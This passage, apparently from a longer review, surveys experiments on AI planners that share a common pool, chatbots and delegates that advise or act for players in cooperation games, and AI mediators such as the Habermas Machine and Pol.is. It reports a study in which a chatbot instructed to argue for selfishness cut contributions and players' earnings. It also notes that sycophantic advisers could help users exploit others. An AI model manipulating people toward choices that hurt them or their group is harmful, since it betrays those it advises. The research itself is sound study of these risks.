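Gini coefficients were low under equal and mixed shares mostly because the pool usually collapsed before anyone could take much. The pool did not last reliably longer under the AI planner than under proportional shares, but more players were still taking part. In the AI games that lasted to the end, groups that took home more also tended to be more equal, while under proportional shares, richer groups were less equal.

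In longer simulations with virtual players, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI planner before running out, compared with 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. The number of rounds under the AI planner varied widely, with a standard deviation of 251.

### Temporary exclusion

The AI planner also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds. While a player was out, the others' returns could replenish the pool. The planner then made the excluded player a generous offer, which gave them something to return.

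The planner was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was nearly full. To check that it was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false readings in simulated games. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the planner acted much like the proportional rule when the reading was a tenth of the true size, and shared more equally when the reading was too high.

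Some exclusions were harder to justify, such as when the planner cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Its reward was the group's total earnings, so unfairness to one player was penalized only if it reduced that total.

### Replacing the planner with a readable rule

The researchers then tried to write a simple rule that did the same job. They kept the formula with *w* but let *w* depend on the size of the pool:

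*w* = (*R* ÷ 200)^*k*

The researchers tried many values of the exponent *k* on virtual players, and 22 produced the highest total. With an exponent that large, the rule shares equally when the pool is full but nearly proportionally otherwise. The value of *w* is 0.32 when the pool holds 190 units, 0.10 at 180, and 0.002 at 150.

This temporarily excludes some players without any instruction to do so. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives only the equal part of the formula, *w* × *R* ÷ 4. With 150 units in the pool, that is 0.07 units, and the player cannot take part because players can return only whole units. They can take part again once the pool rises above about 169 units, where the equal part reaches one unit. They receive 4.4 units when the pool holds 180, and 15.4 when it holds 190.

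In a second experiment with people, the readable rule and the AI planner both produced higher totals than proportional shares, with no reliable difference between the two. The readable rule left players more equal than the AI planner did. The researchers then trained a new planner on a larger set of human games and tested it and the readable rule in 80 groups each. The new planner produced a higher total, but the readable rule again produced less inequality.

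Players clearly preferred the readable rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But some of this preference may have come from how the rules were explained. The researchers told players how the readable rule worked but described only the AI planner's goal, and they deliberately made that description less informative. A government would face the same difference, though, since a one-line formula is easier to explain to the public than a neural network.

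The AI planner was still useful, because studying it gave the researchers the idea of tying equality to the size of the pool. Searching over a single number was then enough to find a rule that nearly matched the planner. In the Democratic AI study, too, a one-line rule, relative effort, came close to the AI scheme and beat it when inequality was greatest. At least in small games like these, a government could use AI to find a good rule and then apply it without the AI. This would also answer much of Danaher's objection to decisions that people cannot understand.

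### Majorities and minorities

A planner can win votes at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues accept this, but consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority, as they usually are in real income distributions. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as the law protects minorities in a democracy.

The experiments don't show that an AI would treat every minority fairly. The AI's scheme did not take everything from the rich player, although the other three could outvote him. But the fund depended on his coins, so mistreating him would have cost the majority money. A minority with few votes and little to contribute, such as people too ill to work, would not have that protection. A better test would give three players 10 coins and the fourth player 2, and check how the AI treated the fourth.

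### The choice of objective

Koster and colleagues argue that rewarding an AI for winning votes spares researchers from imposing their own values. This is only partly true, because the researchers chose majority voting, the participants, the starting splits and the rival rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that does not require researchers to choose rival rules. It starts with a scheme that shares the fund at random. People play two games under it and vote for the one they preferred, and a new planner trains on virtual players that imitate them. After about seven cycles, the resulting scheme was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The researchers still decided whose votes counted and how to combine them.

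The common-pool planner was designed to maximize the group's total earnings, but players preferred the readable rule even in the experiment where it earned the group less. In simulation, the researchers also added a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward. As they increased the penalty, players' earnings became more equal, but the total fell.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds. A system that only adds up existing preferences leaves no room for these. They also worry that the label could make rule by technical experts look more democratic than it is.

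The objection counts strongly against the name but less against the experiment. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way of designing policies and say elected representatives should decide whether to use them. Tacchetti and colleagues also concede that votes alone give "only a limited version of democracy". A mandate that parliament could debate and revoke would answer much of the criticism.

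### Imposed rules

The players in the common-pool game could not talk to one another, make their own rules or punish one another. The researchers excluded these options to test allocation alone. The economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems well through rules they make themselves, and in laboratory games, talking alone can increase cooperation. The AI planner beat simple rules imposed on strangers who could not talk, but it might not beat a group that can discuss the problem. Discussion is less practical when millions of people share a resource, so a planner would probably be more useful there.

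A planner could also make suggestions instead of imposing rules, but these may have little lasting effect. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave people in a common-pool experiment a default amount to take, which they were free to change. A low default reduced what people took only temporarily, and its effect faded faster than that of a high default. The AI planner controlled how much players received, so they could not ignore it as they could a default.

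Binding rules still leave room for manipulation. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these planners are not guaranteed to withstand people who try to exploit them. People who knew their behaviour would become training data could also act strategically to influence the final scheme. They have little chance to learn how to do this in a short game among anonymous strangers, but taxpayers would have years to learn and could get help from accountants.

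### Small stakes and small groups

Players in the Democratic AI study earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and those in the common-pool study averaged about £15 an hour. Pay rates were the same under each scheme, so the low stakes should not bias the comparison between schemes. But people may tolerate being excluded from a game for five rounds more easily than being excluded from a fishery for five seasons.

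Players' inexperience is a smaller concern. In a final common-pool experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half with the AI planner and half with proportional shares. The AI groups took home more in all three games, and their totals grew from the first game to the third, while the totals under proportional shares fell. Players under proportional shares evidently didn't stick to the sustainable amount, even though the researchers had told them that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer.

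The effect of group size is harder to judge. In a group of four, one greedy player can do visible damage, and the planner can easily single them out. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated larger populations in which each person shares several overlapping pools with their neighbours in a network. Equal shares led to almost complete collapse. Proportional shares kept only about half of the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A planner trained by reinforcement learning brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

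Oin and colleagues also found that simple rules could replace their planner. In networks where some people have many more connections than others, the best rule kept people with few connections from running out of resources, rewarded those in the middle according to their contributions, and redistributed more from the best connected. The readable-rule result may therefore extend beyond groups of four. However, the simulation had no human players. It also assumed that anyone whose resources fell below a fixed level could not cooperate at all, which made protecting the poor more valuable. In a real population, some of those people might still contribute, and some well-connected people might leave once the planner began redistributing their resources.

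## Experiments where AI advises or acts for members of a group

The AI planners controlled what every player received, but an adviser or delegate usually serves one member of a group and cannot control what the others do. Players can ignore an adviser, and a delegate may play with other delegates that have different instructions. Experiments with paid participants have measured how much these systems change what people contribute and whether their groups do better as a result.

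### Persuasion for and against the group

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to raise or lower their contributions to a shared fund. They recruited 1,283 people online for 307 collective-risk games, in groups that started with five players. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If a group of five contributed fewer than 30 tokens in total, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost that round's tokens.

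In the games with a chatbot, players made a pledge, talked to the chatbot for at least 30 seconds, and then confirmed or changed the pledge. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a language model, to argue for either higher or lower contributions. In about half of these games, it also tailored its arguments to whether the player had scored as cooperative or individualistic on a questionnaire. Other groups read a fixed message in favour of contributing, and a control group played without a chatbot or a message.

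| Condition | Rounds on target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI for contributing | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI for contributing, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI for selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI for selfishness, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The selfish advice hurt even the players who received it, and those given the tailored version earned 28% less than the control group. The fixed message made almost no difference, so the chance to reconsider a pledge does not explain the chatbots' effects.

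The benefit of the cooperative chatbots mostly faded after the first round, but the harm from the selfish ones was statistically significant in all five rounds.

### Why the harm lasted longer

Møller and colleagues did not test what caused this difference, but players do not seem to have simply stopped listening to the chatbot. The share who wrote to it did not fall significantly, and the number of messages stayed about the same.

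The game probably explains much of it. Control groups of five paid in about 31.5 tokens a round, just above the 30 they needed. If cooperative advice raises the total to 33, players see that they have overpaid and can try keeping a little more next time. One player told the chatbot that the group had collected 31 tokens when the player paid 8, so paying 7 might still be enough. If several players reason this way at once, the surplus disappears.

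Failure does not correct itself in the same way. If a player expects the other four to pay only 15 tokens between them, even paying all 10 of their own would not reach the target. Paying 6 leaves 4 tokens with a 20% chance of keeping them, worth 0.8 on average, while paying nothing is worth 2. A player who expects the group to fall far short therefore does best to pay nothing, so selfish advice in the first round can reduce later contributions by lowering expectations. In the experiment, contributions and results in one round did influence contributions in the next.

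The selfish chatbots may have had a larger effect simply because they suggested bigger changes. They usually suggested cutting a pledge by two or three tokens, while the cooperative chatbots usually suggested adding one. Compared with the control group, contributions rose by about 0.3 tokens with the cooperative chatbots and fell by 0.7 to 0.9 with the selfish ones. Per token of suggested change, the two effects were roughly equal. Contributions also had more room to fall than to rise, since control groups already met the target in three-quarters of rounds.

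Players pushed back more when asked to give more, which suggests that it is harder to persuade people to cooperate. But a fair test would need requests of equal size.

The advice mostly affected players whose inclinations it opposed. Among people classed as cooperative, average contributions differed from the control group's only when the chatbots were selfish. Among individualists, they differed only with the tailored cooperative chatbot.

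### Null results and human advice

Other experiments have found that AI help makes little or no difference to cooperation. Møller and colleagues count *Norms in Conflict* (2026), by Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues, among them, and suggest that such systems had little effect because they supplied information rather than persuasion. The paper's title suggests a different cause, conflicting norms.

The two explanations are compatible, since players who know all the facts can still disagree about what is fair, as in the redistribution game. A number recommended by a chatbot has to reflect one view, and people who hold the other have little reason to follow the recommendation.

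Advice from people seems to work somewhat better than advice from AI. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, had online participants play three games:

- **A stag hunt.** Two players each earn 100 tokens if both take a risk together, while playing safe guarantees 50.
- **A public goods game.** Two players pay into a fund that grows by half.
- **A dictator game.** One player decides how much of 100 tokens to give to another.

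Both kinds of advice made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect. With human advice, the probability of taking the risk in the stag hunt rose by 14%, contributions to the public fund by 19% and gifts by 8%. The human advice appealed more to norms, while the chatbot's focused on reasoning, risk and strategy.

In one part of the experiment, players chose between advice from a chatbot and advice from an earlier player, according to the appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Chatbot or Humanaut?*. People who prefer human advice may be more cooperative to begin with, so the comparison may partly reflect who chose each kind of advice. The stakes were also tiny, since a token was worth one US cent.

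Telling people that an AI adviser is biased may not stop it from influencing them. *AI Advice and Cooperation*, a slide presentation, reports an experiment in which participants played a two-player prisoner's dilemma once. Players cooperated more when a chatbot favoured cooperation and less when it favoured defection, even if they knew about the bias.

### When other people may be using AI

AI can also change the behaviour of people who do not use it. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) recruited 241 people through the University of Bonn. Its main comparison covered 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. About half of them learned that the ban applied to their whole group, and the rest learned that some other members might be using AI.

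All participants played a four-player public goods game once, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. They contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. The paper gives 29%, which is the gap as a share of the lower figure.

The same people then played a weakest-link game. Each player had 20 hours and could put any number of them into a joint project, earning one coin for each hour they kept. Everyone also received 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. If all four put in 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, but any hours a player put in beyond the lowest contribution earned nothing. The researchers predicted that people would put in more hours if others might use AI, because an AI adviser could point out the best joint outcome. Instead, average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4.

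Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI, rating their closeness at about 5 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other condition. They also thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. The share of outright free-riders was nearly the same in both conditions (12% and 13%). People seem to have remained willing to cooperate but believed the group expected less.

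The evidence for this indirect effect is modest. In a standard two-sided test on the published averages for the public goods game, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Participants who heard that others might use AI also learned that the ban did not apply to everyone, so some may have been reacting to an unequal rule.

Related results are mixed. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabian Dvorak's team at the University of Konstanz. More than 3,000 people played five types of two-player games. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, trust, fairness and cooperation fell when people knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, but not when they were unsure whether their partner was a person or an AI. In Bonn, the mere possibility of AI advice seemed to be enough. Atella-Suri and Kube also cite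 a 2025 experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which giving one player a chatbot did not significantly change cooperation but made that player seem more competitive and less warm.

### Delegates that miss the target

A player who uses a delegate cannot reconsider each move during the game. The delegation experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues first appeared as a preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021). The delegates were short sets of rules, not language models. In 15 groups, each player chose one of five ready-made delegates, such as one that always contributed 2 units a round. In another eight groups, players set the rules themselves. Twenty of these 23 groups reached the target.

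Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger experiment with 460 people and got a less favourable result. The table gives the figures for the 2025 experiment's first game:

| | Domingos and colleagues | Terrucha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 6 | 4 |
| Target | 120 | 80 |
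| Chance of losing everything after failure | 90% | 50% |
| Possible payments each round | 0, 2 or 4 | 0, 2 or 4, or any whole number from 0 to 4 |
| Success with delegates | 20 of 23 groups (87%) | 42 of 71 groups (59%) |
| Success without delegates | 8 of 12 groups (67%) | 37 of 44 groups (84%) |

People with delegates contributed more often in the 2025 experiment. When players had three possible payments, groups with delegates also paid in more overall, averaging 92 units in the first game against a target of 80. But they did not succeed more often than groups without delegates. With five possible payments, 91% of groups without delegates succeeded, compared with about half of those with delegates.

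Terrucha and colleagues blame the delegates' lack of precision. Suppose three delegates pay 2 units every round and the fourth pays 1. After ten rounds, the account holds 70 units, 10 short of the target, so all four owners may lose their savings. People playing for themselves would see the shortfall coming and could fill it in the last two rounds. The delegates could respond to the others' previous payments and switch strategy once, but their owners had to write those rules before the game began. As a result, some groups overshot the target and others fell short.

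It is less clear why the earlier groups with delegates did so well. Terrucha and colleagues suggest three reasons. Delegates may be more useful in groups of six, where people find it harder to coordinate. A 90% risk may make people react more emotionally to selfish players, and delegates avoid those reactions. The wider choice of payments also helped people who played for themselves, perhaps because a selfish player could pay 1 instead of nothing and cause less resentment. But the wider choice cannot be the whole explanation, because delegates did not raise the success rate even when players had only the original three payments to choose from.

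The earlier advantage may also have been due to chance. If delegates made no difference, about one time in five there would be a gap at least as large as the one between 20 of 23 groups with delegates and 8 of 12 without them. The 12 groups without delegates also came from a separate experiment. The 2025 study deserves more weight because it has more groups and assigned them all within one design.

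The best result for delegates came when Terrucha and colleagues surprised the groups with a second game and let owners rewrite their delegates' rules. People whose group had failed with delegates raised their contributions, while groups that had failed without delegates tended to contribute little the second time. But only seven groups had failed without delegates. In a press release from the Brussels university VUB, Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, said that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their delegates.

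The 2021 experiment also tried mixed groups of three people and three delegates copied from successful groups. These groups did not show the higher success rate of all-delegate groups. Of the 15 people in mixed groups that failed, 80% thought the humans had contributed more, although the delegates had contributed very slightly more. The sample is small, but the result suggests that delegates may get the blame for a failure they did not cause.

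### Advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's apparent advantage in their bargaining experiment to a "human filter," in which people weaken an adviser's or coach's good proposals by editing or ignoring them.

Players filtered the coach's advice the most. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after its feedback. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Players were more receptive to the adviser. Those who asked it for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

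This explains the coach's poor results better than the adviser's. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created joint gains of 3.20 on average, nearly as much as the delegate's 3.29. The difference was larger for offers players made on their own, which were worth 2.68 in games with an adviser and 3.11 in games with a delegate. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's proposals improved the other offers in the same games, but they concede that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers when the alternative was a delegate.

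A simulation also gives reason to doubt that human interference was the main problem. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 62% of the available gains, although players used it for only about half of their offers. Simulated groups made up entirely of the same AI captured 59.5%. If human interference were the main problem, the all-AI groups should have done better. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the full benefit of delegation may be smaller than the experiment suggests.

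The time limit also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond. A player with a delegate could wait, while players with an adviser or coach had to read the advice and decide in the remaining time.

### The cost of being seen as AI

Zhu and colleagues hid from the other players whether anyone was using AI. Outside the laboratory, people may recognise an AI delegate or have a legal right to know about it, which could change how they treat the person it acts for.

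Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how labelling a player as AI affects bargaining. They analysed data from 2,234 people in 776 groups of three. The players bargained over 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two of them could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision. Players did not see their own label, so they had no reason to act like an AI.

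In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. The penalty began with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled AI also offered less to opponents labelled AI.

About 71% of the earnings gap came from giving "AI" players worse terms when they were included in agreements, and the other 29% came from leaving them out. The gap existed even when all three players agreed to the deal, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was nearly twice as large in groups where most players were labeled human.

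Knowing that the AI represented a person did little to narrow the gap. It was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as acting independently and £0.148 when they described it as a human's delegate. This difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest benefit from the second description.

Every agreement divided the same 12 points, so the label mostly moved money from some members to others and matters more for fairness than for the group's total. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, access to the delegate raised the average player's gains by about 16% over the level without AI, though that estimate is uncertain. The two games differ too much for anyone to subtract one figure from the other, but an 18% penalty could cancel much of the benefit of having a delegate.

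The penalty may depend on the setting. *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that in groups that mixed people and AI, members' behaviour drove cooperation, rather than their identity as human or AI. Godazgar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, note that others have found smaller differences, or none, when AI agents act fairly or group members share cooperative norms. The penalty may be larger in bargaining because players can choose whom to deal with and each point one player gains is lost by another.

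### When advice helps

Advice is most likely to help when people lack information that would make everyone better off. Many trades in the bargaining game benefited both sides, and the AI found larger trades than people usually proposed. In a public goods game, by contrast, the players already know the payoffs. An adviser that explains them accurately may reduce contributions, because each player earns more by free-riding.

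Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each how to play their public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini recommended all 20 hours 95 times. If one member followed Gemini and the other three followed ChatGPT, the Gemini user would typically end up with nothing and the others with 20 coins each. A single recommendation visible to all four members would avoid this, because each would know what the others had been told.

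When group members hold conflicting norms, better information may not be enough, because they first have to agree on what counts as a fair share. An AI that advises each member privately is poorly suited to helping them agree. Tools that work with the whole group, such as AI-written group statements, at least address the disagreement.

A player who would contribute if the others did may not trust them to, and private advice cannot guarantee what they will do. A delegate could guarantee what its owner will do if the owner cannot change it during the game and the others can inspect its rules. Domingos and colleagues suggest telling group members which delegates the others have chosen, since pledges have helped groups in similar games. But the owners must also write rules that reach the target, and some people may be reluctant to reveal that they are using a delegate because of the penalty for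 being seen as AI.

Advice is weakest when people understand the situation, trust the others and still prefer to free-ride. Cooperative persuasion produced only a small gain in the collective-risk game, and most of it faded after the first round. An experiment on dishonesty that Atella-Suri and Kube cite found a similar asymmetry. Advice to cheat increased cheating, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. This held whether a person or an AI wrote the advice, and whether or not participants were told which.

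Köbis and colleagues' results on delegated cheating suggest that users may also prefer an AI that helps them take advantage of others, and a sycophantic adviser would help them do so. A group whose members want to free-ride therefore probably needs different incentives, such as the temporary exclusions in the common-pool game, more than better advice.

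## AI in public deliberation, and what people will accept

An AI mediator works with a whole group instead of advising its members separately. The best-tested one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 UK residents in experiments reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

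### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to one another, and each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. **Opinions.** Each member privately writes between 10 and 200 words.
2. **Drafts.** A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
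4. **Simulated election.** The software combines the predicted rankings and shows the members the leading candidates, which they then rank themselves.
5. **Criticism.** Each member privately criticises the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way.
6. **Final choice.** The members rank the revised statements and say whether they prefer the new winner or the old one.

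The voting rule in the fourth step prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age, two do not, and the model has written three versions of the first view and one of the second. If each member voted only for a favourite, the three supporters might each pick a different version, and the minority's statement would win with two votes against one for each of the others. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that gives the same result however many copies of a statement are on the list.

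The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to members' approval. The system's fairness therefore depends heavily on the second model's predictions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and other researchers, warns that such a model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election would then count votes that those members did not intend.

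### What the trials found

To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and members tended to rate longer statements higher. Members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

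Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators, like the referees in the redistribution game, were amateurs with brief training, so the result is only weak evidence of how the AI would compare with professional mediators.

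The main experiments had 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time, and their positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a five-person group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person in a group of five switching from the minority to the majority in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

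In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator who consults people privately and drafts a compromise. The AI's main advantage would then be speed, since it takes seconds to do what takes a person minutes.

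Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the statements ignored minorities. They used software to place each opinion and each statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much each side had influenced the wording. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. They had 29% of the influence on first drafts and 36% after the criticism step. Even so, where members disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

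The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for such assemblies, selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as in the earlier tests. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

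### Objections to mediated agreement

Several critics object to the goal of agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely endorsed wording may work against the kind of discussion Habermas wanted. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. The later essay adds that the statements are proposals, which members can reject.

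This reply is only partly convincing. Although the system can write "we agree on X but not on Y", it selects statements it predicts people will approve of, and a vague statement gives them little to object to. The essay concedes that the same method might produce short, bland statements in very large groups.

Palomo Hernández, another critic whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises, rightly points out that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The essay's best answer is that the voting rule, at least, can be inspected and changed. For example, an organiser could give minorities extra weight. An earlier version of the system let researchers try a rule based only on the most dissatisfied member.

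The third complaint is about what people lose when they do not meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine, recommends that AI support the human and relational side of deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* accepts that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may still fail if they do not trust one another enough to carry it out.

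The essay nevertheless argues that scale could be a large benefit. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. Residents could check the statements at each level. Nobody has shown that this works, and it could disadvantage scattered minorities. If one person at every table objects to a new road, the objectors are a tenth of the town but are outnumbered nine to one in every discussion. Objectors who all live on one street, by contrast, might fill a whole table.

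### How Pol.is finds common ground

On Pol.is, also written Polis, participants post short statements and vote on other people's, usually by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to one another, so they cannot get into arguments. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group, rather than trying to write one statement for everybody.

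To do this, Pol.is multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose that 80 participants fall into one group and 20 into another:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants agree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the new service | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| License and insure all drivers | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote would put the ban first, while Pol.is puts licensing first by a wide margin. (The actual formula also makes a small correction for statements with few votes.) The Pol.is method gives the smaller group a near-veto, which helps in finding compromises but makes the result depend heavily on how the software draws the groups and who votes. *Sorting a Public?*, a critical study of Taiwan's use of Pol.is, examines how the algorithm, the moderators and the comments each shaped the outcome.

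### Public uses in Taiwan and Kentucky

In the Taiwanese case, vTaiwan, a forum run by volunteers and officials, used Pol.is in 2015 to ask how the government should regulate Uber. In an article excerpted by Nishio in *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, wrote that four groups of opinion merged into two within days, and that members of one wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration. MIT Technology Review reported that as participants reworded their statements to attract votes from the other side, seven statements won almost universal approval. One was that drivers should be able to work for several fleets and platforms at once. Tang took the seven statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along the same lines.

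The agreement did not last. In 2019 the government enacted Regulation 103-1, which stopped rental-car companies from providing taxi-like trips through Uber. Uber complained that officials had ignored its requests for open dialogue, and cited a survey in which 77% of respondents opposed the change. Uber had an obvious interest, but an editorial in the Taipei Times (2019) also criticized the change and pointed out that politicians had strong reasons to court taxi drivers' votes. A Pol.is consensus has no legal force, so it can influence a regulation but cannot protect it from later lobbying.

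The largest recent American case is in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where leaders expect the surrounding Warren County to grow to as many as 200,000 residents by 2050. PBS reported that nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's residents, took part in "What Could BG Be?", an online consultation held over 33 days in early 2025. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped summarise the results. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), participants proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. On average, each person cast about 125 votes and each idea received about 250, so most participants never voted on most ideas.

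The county's top official, Doug Gorman, told the local paper that redeveloping the riverfront had more than 80% support (Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*). The April 2026 strategic plan draws on the consultation for its recommended initiatives, and planning staff have sorted the votes into the categories of the county's land-use plan. But Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes goals still in draft and reports disagreement, particularly over land use. More than a year after the vote, residents could not yet trace their input into a land-use rule.

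Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. Bowling Green gives this view some support, since gathering a million votes there took a month and turning them into draft goals took more than a year.

### People who lose the vote

Even with a good mediator, some people will not get the result they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other participants' experiences makes those people more willing to accept the result. Their system has two parts. In the first, an AI interviews each participant for about 45 minutes about their life, work and views on three employment policies, including a $30 minimum wage.

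The second part is an interactive chart. A language model uses each interview transcript to predict how strongly the person supports a policy and to identify the relevant experiences. Each interviewee is a small figure on the chart, positioned by predicted support and the relevance of their experiences. Users must open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support. In each profile, they can read a short life story and hear extracts in the person's own voice. Users can also dispute the system's prediction about themselves. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time.

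The experiment randomly assigned 181 US participants to have the interview, the chart, both or neither. Everyone voted on the three policies and was then told that each decision had gone against them. The researchers had fixed these outcomes in advance, and chose which profiles appeared on the chart so that the crowd seemed to support each decision.

Among people without an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood better how the group had reached it, by 0.77. They also saw people with other views as more rational and more worthy of respect. They were somewhat more willing to comply with the decision, by 0.34, though this result falls just short of statistical significance. The chart did not make them more curious about other participants or meaningfully change their support for the policies.

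The benefit was much smaller for people who had also given an interview. The chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, though interviewees did feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. In a real consultation, the people who share their experiences would usually also vote, so the smaller trust figure may be the better guide.

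It is also unclear how much the voices mattered. People without the chart saw little more than the result, and several who had it told the researchers they valued seeing how others voted, so a plain table of votes might have achieved part of the effect.

The results were staged, and one participant who did not see the chart suspected that the process was rigged. Those who saw the chart trusted the process more, although the crowd it showed was also rigged. A government could use the same tool to make people content with a decision it had already made, so losers' consent is worth measuring only alongside a check that the count was honest.

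### Agreement and the quality of a decision

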